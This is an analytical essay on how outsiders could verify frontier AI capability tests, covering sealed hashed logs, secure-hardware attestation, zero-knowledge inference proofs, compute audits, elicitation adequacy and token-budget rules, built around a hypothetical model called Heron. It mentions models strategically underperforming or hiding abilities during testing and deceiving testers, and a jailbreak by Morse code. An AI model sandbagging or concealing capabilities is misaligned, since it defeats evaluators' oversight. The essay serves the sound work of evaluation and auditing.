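A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. With a good formula, changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the file or construct a second file with the same one. Heron's developer could use it as follows:

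1. It collects the test log, *L*, and adds a long random number, *r*.
2. It computes the hash, *h* = H(*r*, *L*), and sends only *h* to the escrow holder, who publishes it with the date.
3. When someone opens the seal, the developer hands over *r* and *L*, and investigators compute the hash again.
4. If the result equals *h*, the log is the one that existed on that date. If not, someone has changed it.

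The random number prevents people from guessing the log's contents. If the log were just the line "Heron solved 6 of 50 tasks", anyone could hash all 51 possible versions and see which one matched.

A developer can also commit to 1,000 transcripts in a way that lets it reveal them one at a time. It hashes each transcript, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. To prove that a transcript belongs to the set, it reveals that transcript and ten hashes, and the other 999 transcripts stay secret. Investigators could therefore read Heron's failures without seeing its working exploits.

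Logs designed to expose tampering are well established. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that they predate current AI systems and that Certificate Transparency, the public record of websites' security certificates, has standardised the method. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends the same type of log for AI decisions on funding. An agency could only add entries, and anyone could detect a later deletion or change.

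But a hash protects only what the developer puts in the file. The developer could test Heron for a week, delete the best run and hash the rest. A digital signature on the log wouldn't help. *FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Song (2026), describes a signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect", and the same is true of a signed log.

Developers could make attempts harder to omit by sealing records before they know the results. They would deposit the test plan first, then send a numbered entry to a sealed log at the start of every attempt and another at the end. An unfinished attempt would show up as a start entry with no matching end entry. Attempts made outside the logging system would still not appear in the log.

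### Secrets on both sides

A matching hash also doesn't show that Heron produced the transcripts, since the developer could have used a weaker model. An outsider could check this by running the test, but the developer wants to protect its weights and training methods, and the tester wants to protect its tasks. A developer that saw the tasks could train on them, and in fields such as cybersecurity they may contain dangerous information. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem.

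Volkswagen's cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and behaved differently during it. An AI developer wouldn't need such signs, since it usually knows when someone is testing its model and controls the computers the model runs on. Bucknall and colleagues point out that most outside tests go through the developer's own interface, where it can record every question. Testers can't check whether it keeps a promise not to. Partly for this reason, the creators of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of tasks and kept their fully hidden set away from it.

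Hashes solve part of the problem. If the developer commits to a hash of the weights, it can't later present another version as the one tested. A tester can likewise commit to its tasks and scoring rules before it sees the model, and show afterwards that it didn't change them to get a worse result. Neither side has to reveal anything in advance. But hashes alone don't let them run the test without exposing the weights or the tasks.

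### Attesting a score with secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses one for safety tests:

1. The environment starts up, and the hardware signs a statement of exactly which software is running.
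2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted tasks and test code.
3. The environment decrypts the material, computes hashes of the model and the test, and runs the test.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links those hashes to the score, which goes into a public log.

Anyone can then check that a model with a given hash got a given score on a given test. But the prototype's test code outputs only a total score, so to re-examine elicitation, investigators would also need the environment to produce encrypted transcripts for the sealed record.

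The prototype was far from frontier scale. It ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU). The paper gives the extra cost over a GPU as 21.7 times, but its table shows that this figure is for ordinary processors without the secure environment. With the secure environment, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU cost of $0.12.

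At that price and speed, Heron's 1,000 attempts of 5 million tokens each would cost $290,000 and take one machine 86 years, even if Heron were as small as the Llama model. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. However, the largest models must run across several GPUs, which the secure mode didn't support at the time.

The set-up also lowered the score. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the compressed model in the secure environment scored 51.4%, while the full version on the GPU scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to the compression and a smaller context size. In a test of dangerous abilities, such a drop would itself be under-elicitation, because the hardware would certify a score that was too low.

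Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware. Researchers have found several ways to attack such environments. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several manufacturers' systems, so that each party can choose which signature to believe. But a single broken system could then leak the weights or the tasks.

### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that doesn't rely on the manufacturer. It lets someone convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to show that a model with secret weights achieves a stated score on public test questions.

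Heron's developer would first publish a commitment to the weights, much like the hash of the log. After each answer, a program would express the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and generate a proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy them. Anyone with the commitment, the question, the answer and the proof could check this without seeing the weights, and the check would fail if another model had written the answer. They could then grade the answer themselves.

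Generating proofs of a model's inference used to be too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one GPU. That is roughly 290,000 times the older rate, though the two systems differ in many ways. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Generating proofs takes some 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

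FlashProve still couldn't handle a test of hacking ability. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and can only prove the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no random sampling. One of Heron's attempts could be almost 5,000 times as long. Processing 5 billion tokens at FlashProve's speed would take a single GPU about 17 months, which is probably manageable for a developer with hundreds of GPUs. The 1,024-token limit is the harder obstacle, because an agent working on an exploit has to refer back to much more text than that.

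Developers also couldn't seal ordinary transcripts now and prove them exactly later. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from normal use matched the first choice of the model's whole-number version at every token. FlashProve's looser check allows differences but gives a weaker guarantee.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that can prove whole replies in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, for models with about 30 billion parameters. A 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. But the system's proofs are not zero-knowledge and would eventually leak secret weights, so Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are already public. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports experiments with proofs of training for fine-tuning models of up to 13 billion parameters.

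Faster methods check only random parts of the work. With the protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a developer can commit to every step of a model's calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveal whichever steps the checker picks. The paper compares this with an older zero-knowledge system that took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each check with the faster protocol reveals some of the model's weights, which might be acceptable if the checker is a trusted escrow holder, but a competitor should never see them.

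The most practical early use is probably a narrower one, in which an auditor confirms that the public is using the version of a model that the developer tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on verification, considers it technically feasible with current methods to prove which version is running.

### The missing 3,000 GPU-hours

Investigators can look for runs missing from the sealed log by comparing it with the developer's computing records. They need this check because neither secure hardware nor a zero-knowledge proof shows that the developer sealed every run. Suppose Heron's sealed log contains 6,000 attempts that used 9,000 GPU-hours, or 1.5 GPU-hours each, but the computing records list 12,000 GPU-hours for evaluation. The missing 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for another 2,000 attempts, so the developer has to explain them.

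| Developer's explanation | GPU-hours | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs reserved but idle | 1,100 | Records of activity and power use |
| Runs that crashed | 700 | Error messages and partial transcripts |
| Work on the scaffold | 500 | Dated changes to the code |
| Tests of another model charged to Heron | 200 | The other model's sealed log |
| None | 500 | |

Some idle GPU time is normal. The crashed runs and the scaffold work are more troubling, because the log should have included them even if the explanations are true. The last 500 hours are only about 4% of the total, but that is enough time for 333 attempts. If an unreported set-up let Heron succeed 2% of the time, 333 independent attempts would produce about seven successes on average, with a 99.9% chance of at least one.

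Even a much smaller gap could hide an important result. The 149 attempts needed to be 95% sure of a success at that rate would use only about 224 GPU-hours, less than 2% of the 12,000. The investigators would therefore have to account for more than 98% of the computing time to rule out a run of that size, and most companies probably don't track it that precisely.

Even if the test log matches the computing records perfectly, the developer could have charged a hidden run to its research budget or rented GPUs elsewhere, so investigators need computing records for the whole company. A cloud provider's invoices are an independent check, but if the developer owns its GPUs, the cluster records come from the same company as the log. Comparing the records is still worthwhile because a developer that wants to hide a run would have to falsify both sets and keep them consistent.

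### Theft, dangerous contents and old software

An archive of frontier models would attract thieves. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists model theft, manipulation and data leaks as risks of remote evaluation, with hostile states among the likely attackers. It recommends secure hardware, work on the developer's premises and confidentiality agreements. The best protection for sealed records is not to make a second copy of the weights. The developer already has to guard its own copy, but it would also have to guard old versions that it might otherwise have deleted.

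The transcripts are also dangerous because those of successful attacks show how to repeat them. Most software exploits lose their value as people install updates, so a transcript from a hacking test should be less harmful after five years, but instructions for making a pathogen remain usable. A government laboratory that already handles such material would be a better holder for the pathogen transcripts than a private escrow company.

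Sealing test records costs little, since computing hashes takes almost no time and storage is cheap. Most of the expense is staff time spent recording every run properly. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs cost far more, but developers can start keeping and hashing their logs without either, and regulators have no good reason to wait for them.

Old tests also become hard to run again. The scaffold may need discontinued software, and websites that the model used during the test will have changed. Even if everything is preserved, the model may give different outputs. Solberg explains that results can change with the low-level code on the chip and with how many requests it processes together, and a single different token can change everything the model writes afterwards. Investigators who rerun Heron's test should therefore expect a similar success rate but not identical transcripts,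 and a small difference doesn't indicate fraud. The escrow holder could rerun a few tasks each year to catch failures in the archive while the people who built the test can still fix them.

### A weak test can have perfect records

Suppose the developer had sealed the records of its two-day test of Heron, which used one prompt and no debugger. The hashes would match, the hardware's signature would be valid and every GPU-hour would have an entry in the log, so the investigators could conclude that the report was faithful. But sealing by itself would not make the test any stronger or show whether the effort was adequate.

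But the investigators would have the records they need to look into that. They could see from the transcripts that Heron never had a debugger. They could then load the preserved weights, add a debugger that was available at the time of the test, and see whether Heron wrote the exploits it had failed to write. If it did, someone would still have to decide whether a competent developer should have tried one.

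## The case that adequacy cannot be verified

Sceptics argue that nobody can verify that a developer tested hard enough, however much access outsiders get. Investigators who opened Heron's sealed records could add a debugger and see what the developer had missed. That case is easy to judge because any competent tester would have supplied a debugger. But suppose the developer had supplied one and tried eleven prompts over six weeks, and Heron had still failed. An inspector could find out whether a seventh week would have changed the result only by running the tests for another week, and would then face the same question about an eighth.

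### The argument in six steps

1. A capability test gives only a lower bound. It shows that the model can do at least what it did.
2. New prompts, tools and training methods keep raising what the same model can do.
3. Nobody knows what resources future attackers will have.
4. A model may hold back during a test.
5. Therefore no finite amount of testing can show that a score is close to the capability ceiling.
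6. Therefore "enough" testing is a matter of judgement, which outsiders can't verify.

This version of the argument is reconstructed from sources that defend different steps, and most of them stop before the last one. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on governing AI for hacking, comes closest to the full argument. It combines the lower bound, the chance that someone with a better scaffold or more computing power will beat the developer's score, and the chance that a model will underperform strategically. But it then lists duties that a developer can still meet, so it doesn't support the sixth step.

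Apollo Research, which audits AI models, concedes in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* that current audits can at best prove that a model has a dangerous ability, not that it lacks one. This is because audits mostly test behaviour, and tools for studying a model's inner workings are too limited. Apollo expects better tools to allow stronger claims, so this part of the argument may not always hold.

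OpenAI makes the second step when it says it treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes an AI system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. The system already had the knowledge, so a version trained not to refuse would probably have revealed it, but a new tool or training method is harder to anticipate.

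Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have. Elicitation can also become cheaper after release. If the cost of running a model halves every year, an elicitation effort that costs $1 million at release will cost $125,000 three years later, which brings it within reach of much poorer attackers, provided they can still get the model.

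Barnett and Thiergart name strategic underperformance as one way testing could fail to reach a model's true limit. If a model holds back, OpenAI says it would either use an elicitation method that overcomes this or set a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. But to set that bound, testers need some idea of the ability the model is hiding. Whether they can detect such behaviour is an empirical question, but the sceptic's argument requires only that it could go undetected.

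### How much a clean result can prove

The fifth step is partly arithmetic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defines an "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between acceptable and elevated risk, for a given testing budget. This ceiling is unrelated to the limit of a model's ability.

Suppose an acceptable version of Heron would write a working exploit in 1% of attempts and a dangerous version in 2%. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the odds in favour of the acceptable version rise by a factor of

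(0.99 / 0.98)ⁿ.

For 100 attempts, that is about 2.8. If the two rates were 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor would be only 1.05, so the testers would learn almost nothing from a hundred failures. Rescoring or combining the same hundred results can't raise the factor. A single success would still roughly double the odds that Heron was the dangerous version.

By the same formula, ten thousand failures would shift the odds by a factor of about 150 even at the lower rates. So a finite amount of testing can give strong evidence about how often a model succeeds with one set-up. The fifth step is true because nobody tried some of the other set-ups, and no such formula exists for those.

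*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how such a disaster might happen, points out that the limits of evaluation create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden dangerous ability. Heron, for example, may have failed for six weeks because it can't write exploits. People who accept all this still disagree about who should decide what to do under that uncertainty.

### Leaving the judgement with the developer

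Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own leaders make the decisions. The company first runs automated tests on a new model, with warning levels set in advance. If it scores below those levels, the internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. It bases its decision on "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. A board committee provides oversight.

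OpenAI also decides whether a model needs outside testing, which happens "when available and feasible", and the advisory group can choose whether to seek an independent opinion. A weak test is therefore dangerous at the start, because a low automated score can end the inquiry before anyone tests the model more thoroughly. The framework does tell testers to use the best available scaffolds, so Heron's two-day test would fall short of OpenAI's stated approach, but it would be up to the company's own employees to notice the shortfall.

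The best argument for discretion is that fixed rules become outdated. After the Hugging Face breach and the first evidence about Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach than its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of that framework dates from 2023. A law that had copied the framework's 2023 procedures would now bind developers to methods that OpenAI itself considers insufficient. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also asked for room for different technical approaches in a later proposal for common safety standards.

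OpenAI's discretion worked fairly well with Astra. The company discounted the model's perfect score on ExploitBench because of possible contamination, and a rule based on that score would not have accounted for this. But it then used the same kind of judgement to conclude that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it had a financial reason to do so.

Developers can also use flexibility to avoid explaining themselves. Stelling and colleagues describe one company's framework that lists prompts, fine-tuning and tools as ways to avoid underestimating a model. The company gives no evidence that these efforts are thorough enough and doesn't connect them to what attackers might do. Stelling and colleagues still gave the framework 50% on this point, which seems generous because the list contains nothing an outsider could use to judge whether the company had done enough.

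The case for leaving the decision to the developer also needs a premise that is missing from the six steps, which is that the developer's knowledge outweighs its conflict of interest. If nobody can verify that testing was adequate, the developer can't either, so uncertainty alone is no reason to let it decide. It knows the model better than anyone else, but it also profits from a low score.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

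Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, start from much the same uncertainty and want regulators to count it against the developer. They mainly argue that a low score supports a claim of safety only if several assumptions are true, and that if the developer can't justify them, nobody should infer anything about the model beyond its results on the particular tests used.

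They list three assumptions for an existing model. One is that the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. For misuse, this means finding every route that attackers could find, which is difficult when the attacker may be a state. This is even harder for a model acting on its own, because the model may notice routes that no human has considered.

The proxy tasks must also be valid, meaning that a model that fails the proxy can't do the real task. Suppose Heron fails to write an exploit for a known flaw. Only if breaking into a hospital's network requires that skill can its developer infer that Heron couldn't do it. If Heron could get in by tricking an employee into revealing a password, the inference fails.

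The third assumption is that elicitation is adequate, which they consider easier to justify for misuse by people than for harm a model causes on its own.

Developers also use today's tests to decide whether to train a stronger model. They look for precursors, which are weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions behind this plan:

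- The developer has considered the ways in which future models could cause harm.
- The proxy tasks measure the precursors well.
- A model can't gain the dangerous ability without first having the precursors.
- The testers elicit the precursors adequately.
- Enough additional training separates the precursors from the dangerous ability for a test to catch them in time.
- The developer tracks everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as computing power.
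- Its forecasts from these inputs are accurate.

They think tracking inputs is feasible if developers have to report honestly. They are much less confident that precursors will appear before dangerous abilities, since both may emerge together from a common cause. Forecasters could earn trust with a record of accurate forecasts, but none exists, and there may be too few generations of models to build one before the models become dangerous.

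They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, except where publication would help attackers. Independent experts would review the justifications. Development, and some deployments, would have to stop if tests reveal a sufficiently high probability of danger, if the developer provides no justification, or if the reviewers find the justification inadequate. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

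Barnett and Thiergart believe that several of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so a regulator that applied this rule strictly would have to halt work on high-risk models now, even if the tests had found no danger. They still want developers to run the tests, because they can reveal danger. They object only to developers using the results to argue for safety when the assumptions haven't been justified.

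Like everyone else, reviewers can't determine the upper limit of a model's capabilities, but they can reject a bad justification without being able to certify a perfect one. When they can't tell whether a justification is good enough, the burden of proof decides what happens. An unresolved question about Heron ends in a release if the developer has the benefit of the doubt, but in a halt under Barnett and Thiergart's rule.

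The drawback is that some harmless models would never get built. That may be justified if the danger is an engineered pandemic, but it is harder to defend if the worst plausible outcome is a wave of hacking that software updates would soon end. *Declare and Justify* doesn't work out how serious the danger must be to justify losing those models.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* proposes less drastic duties. Developers would publish a score as a lower bound, along with the test conditions, and keep monitoring a model for as long as they control access to it. For a model with public weights, they would have to do the elicitation before release, because they lose control afterwards. The paper's argument also implies that developers who can't tell what others will elicit from a model have a reason to limit who can use it.

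OpenAI has moved some way towards accepting a burden of proof. In August 2026, it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. Altman and Brockman later proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, but InfoCom notes that they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Barnett and Thiergart would make the developer justify a low score, whereas Altman and Brockman would require proof of safeguards only when a model approached a threshold, and weak testing can make a model look far from one.

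### Judging effort without knowing the ceiling

The sixth step doesn't follow from the fifth unless "enough" means close to the ceiling. If "enough" means what a stated standard requires, outsiders may be able to check whether the testing met that standard.

Suppose a standard required Heron's developer to supply a debugger and web access, make 20 attempts at each task, spend $200,000, and try every relevant technique published at least a month before the test. An inspector could check the tools and attempts from the transcripts and the spending from invoices. Checking the techniques would take more expertise, but the inspector would still be checking work already done, so a technique invented next year would not change the result. Uncertainty about attackers' budgets makes it harder to choose the $200,000 figure, but not to check whether the developer spent it. The developer would have met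 the standard even if Heron held back. This does not show that anyone can write a standard that is both detailed enough to check and demanding enough to matter.

The argument is even weaker against checking whether a report is faithful. Whether Heron failed all hundred attempts is a matter of fact. An outsider may struggle to find out, but better records can make that easier.

Courts make similar judgements about care in negligence cases. A driver who watched the road and kept to the speed limit may still have hit someone, and a court can find that she drove carefully without proof that an accident was impossible. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

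B < P × L,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose adding a debugger costs $2,000 of an engineer's time and a missed ability could lead to a $100 million attack. Leaving the debugger out is negligent if it raises the chance of such an attack by more than 1 in 50,000. A court could find negligence without a precise estimate and without knowing the full extent of Heron's abilities.

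The formula is less helpful for expensive precautions. If the developer skipped a $2 million fine-tuning experiment, the break-even probability would be 1 in 50, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the real probability was higher or lower. So outsiders can say with some confidence that a developer was wrong to skip a cheap precaution, but the sceptic is right that the last and most expensive improvements remain a matter of judgement.

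Courts also have the advantage of usually judging a precaution after the harm, when they can examine how it happened. A regulator has to judge Heron's testing before anyone has misused the model, because damages paid afterwards would be a poor remedy for a pandemic.

### The risk of false comfort

The sceptic can answer the comparison with negligence by pointing out that a court's finding that a driver was careful doesn't help the person she hit. A regulator wants to prevent attacks, and proof that a developer tested diligently helps only if diligent testing usually finds dangerous abilities. If effort is a weak guide to whether testers have found the most a model can do, officials could relax when they shouldn't because a developer has a certificate of adequate effort.

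Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous ability. A careless test finds it in 4 of those 20 models and a diligent test finds it in 12, and neither test raises false alarms. Developers add safeguards when a test finds the ability, and otherwise release the model without them.

| Policy | Models released without extra safeguards | Dangerous models among them | Harmless models with needless safeguards |
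|---|---|---|---|
| Accept low scores from careless tests | 96 | 16 |0 |
| Accept low scores only from verified diligent tests, which every developer runs | 88 | 8 | 0 |
| Require safeguards whatever the score | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Verification halves the number of dangerous models released without safeguards if officials would otherwise have believed careless tests. But if they would otherwise have required safeguards for every model, the certificates make matters worse, because eight dangerous models are now released without them. The comparison also depends on an invented figure, that diligent tests find 60% of dangerous abilities. If they found 95%, only one dangerous model would be released without safeguards, but nobody knows the true rate.

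Apollo Research, whose business is auditing, accepts that audits could do more harm than good if people misjudge how much assurance they provide, or if developers use them to cover for weak safety practices. Developers might also do less safety work of their own because they expect auditors to catch problems, and then use the audit as a legal defence after an accident. Another worry is that the models that pass every test may include those best at deceiving testers. Apollo still expects audits to be strongly beneficial if auditors communicate their limits carefully and test methods improve. It has an interest in that conclusion, and however carefully auditors word their findings, a company's marketing department may shorten "met the stated standard" to "independently verified".

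The objection is strongest against a regulator that would replace safeguards with certificates. It is much weaker where developers already release models on the basis of their own low scores, which is closer to present practice. A regulator can also limit the damage by refusing to treat the certified score as the most a model can do. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi's post about an early version of the framework, argued that developers should assume others can go beyond what the developers themselves can demonstrate, and set their thresholds accordingly. For instance, if Heron's developer has to act at a score of 50%, a certified 45% shouldn't exempt it from preparing safeguards.

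A certificate is least reassuring when the worry is that Heron might cause harm on its own. There is then no attacker whose effort testers can match, and Heron may have a reason to hide what it can do. A developer could therefore meet every requirement in a standard of effort and still learn very little about the danger.

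## Whether a checkable standard of adequate effort exists

No finite test reaches the limit of what a model can do, but a regulator could still require a stated amount of effort. That would settle the dispute over letting the developer decide what counts as "enough" only if someone can write the requirement as a rule that two verifiers would apply the same way. One way to check a rule is to give two competent teams the same test records and see whether they reach the same verdict. "Elicit thoroughly" would probably fail this check. "Make 20 attempts at each task" would pass, but a developer could comply by making all 20 with a bare prompt, so a useful rule must also be hard to satisfy without real effort.

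### Matching an attacker's budget and skill

Developers already say they try to match a plausible attacker. A verifier could compare the developer's invoices with the attacker's assumed budget, and its testers' experience with the attacker's assumed skill. Skill is harder to compare than money. UK AISI points out that attackers differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques and their knowledge of the subject, as well as in computing power. With the same $50,000, a biologist who can't build a scaffold would get different results from a programmer who can't judge a laboratory protocol.

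A developer could technically meet this standard without testing hard, either by assuming a weak attacker or by spending the whole budget on near-identical attempts. OpenAI recommends testing with the set-up and budget "a capable user would reasonably use", which rules out neither. A regulator could prevent the first by specifying the attacker's resources, such as two people with five years' experience in security, $200,000, four weeks and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Two verifiers could check all of that from staff records and invoices, but they might still disagree about whether the testers spent the money well.

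### Testing until the score stops rising

A developer could instead keep raising the token budget until the score levels off. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* contains a formula that verifiers could borrow, although its authors use it only to describe their results:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here *y(B)* is the score at the highest budget tested, *y(B/2)* is the score at half that budget, and *g* is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The paper calls growth weak when *g* is below 1.

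Two verifiers with the same logs would calculate the same *g*. They wouldn't need separate runs at each budget, because for any lower budget they could count only the successes that the longest runs reached within it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a paper on AI agents for computer security, treats comparing budgets this way as the most credible method.

But a curve may be flat because a time limit or a cap on steps stopped the model before it used all its tokens. In a small test, the curve can also look flat by luck. Suppose a model's score rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in tokens, or 3.6 points per doubling. A developer that makes only 50 attempts has about a 16% chance of seeing no new success in the last doubling, and would then pass. With 500 attempts, that chance is almost zero.

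*Beyond Success Rate* gives an example of this uncertainty. Doubling the spending cap for the model DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by 0.9 points, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9. A gain of 6.9 points per doubling would be about 23 points per tenfold increase, so the result doesn't show that the score had leveled off.

A developer could also show a flat curve for one kind of effort and leave out another. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the scores of all six models on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, levelled off within 16,000 tokens. But the average success rate rose from 50% to 78% when the researchers split the maximum budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. A plateau rule should therefore cover the number of attempts as well as their length.

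### Where scores have levelled off

Scores on hacking tests have mostly kept rising as models are given more tokens. OpenAI cites a 59% gain between 10 million and 100 million tokens, but this was the largest gain the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, not a typical one. One exercise, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company. AISI reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, over about ten runs each with up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI expects performance would probably improve further with an even larger budget.

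The Institute found the same pattern on shorter hacking tasks, in work with Irregular, which runs its own cyber evaluations. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the Institute's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points. All ten models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* were still gaining more than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at 50 million tokens.

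AISI's newer *More compute, more capability* reports similar results, with still higher scores for the latest models above 100 million tokens. Like METR, AISI also measures ability by task length. The length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

The benefit of extra tokens varies in other subjects. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points, but the researchers used only 12 problems. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see if it works.

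So the plateau rule is hardest to meet in hacking, where regulators have good reason to want it. A law requiring a plateau there would set a standard that the Institute itself often failed to meet. A plateau also doesn't mean that a model is weak. Of the five models tested on The Last Ones, the two that levelled off were the oldest, which apparently could get no further, and Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the attack.

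A minimum budget based on the length of the task is more practical. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. If Heron's tasks would take an expert a week and the developer stopped each attempt at 5 million tokens, a verifier could reject the low score without running the model. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, so the minimum is better for identifying a budget that is far too small than for certifying one that is large enough. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra tokens stop helping agents solve harder tasks.

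### Is Heron below 50%?

Suppose Heron's developer has to add safeguards if the model can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer raises the budget in steps:

| Tokens per attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% |
| 10 million | 32% |
| 100 million | 44% |
| 1 billion | 56% (projected) |

The score rises by 12 points with each tenfold increase, so for a budget of *T* tokens it is

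score = 20 + 12 × log₁₀(T / 1 million).

This line crosses 50% at about 316 million tokens, roughly three times the highest budget tested. The developer can truthfully say that Heron never scored above 44%, but it can't support a claim that Heron would score below 50% for an attacker who can use 1 billion tokens per attempt.

Such an attacker wouldn't need to be rich. In AISI's cyber tests, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. If cost rose in proportion to the limit, an attempt with 1 billion tokens would cost about $200 on average and at most about $1,200.

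Heron might not score 56%, because the projection assumes that the next tenfold increase helps as much as the last two, that the scaffold can keep track of an attempt ten times as long, and that enough of the unsolved tasks are difficult rather than impossible for Heron. The gains must shrink eventually, because no score can exceed 100%. But even if the next increase added only half as much, Heron would reach exactly 50%.

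The projected 56% is also uncertain because of chance. If the scores come from one attempt at each of 100 tasks, its 95% range is about 43–69%, even if the line stays straight. AISI treats it as an open question whether the results of expensive runs can be forecast from cheaper ones. The projection is therefore a good reason to reject the developer's claim, but not to declare that Heron has crossed the threshold.

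The developer could settle the matter by running the test at 1 billion tokens. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $100,000 to $600,000 at the same rates. A large developer can afford that, but outside testers may not be able to. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes them as facing rising computing costs and shorter testing periods.

The example also shows that a 50% threshold is incomplete unless it specifies a budget. Brown's 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, proposes evaluating models by plotting their performance against computing power, and updating safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use.

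AISI also suggests choosing the token limit with the lowest cost per success. This would be a poor stopping rule for Heron because, of the limits tested, it would choose 1 million tokens, where Heron scores only 20%. At that limit, Heron uses at most 5 million tokens per success. At a limit of 100 million, it uses at least 127 million per success, because most attempts fail and use all their tokens.

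### Matching the best public scaffold

A rule could require the developer's score to be at least as high as Heron's score with a public scaffold. This is easy to check if the rule names the scaffold. If it only requires "the best" scaffold, two verifiers may choose different ones, since the best scaffold for one task or model can be mediocre for another. OpenAI thinks a custom scaffold for every task and system would be ideal but is impractical at present.

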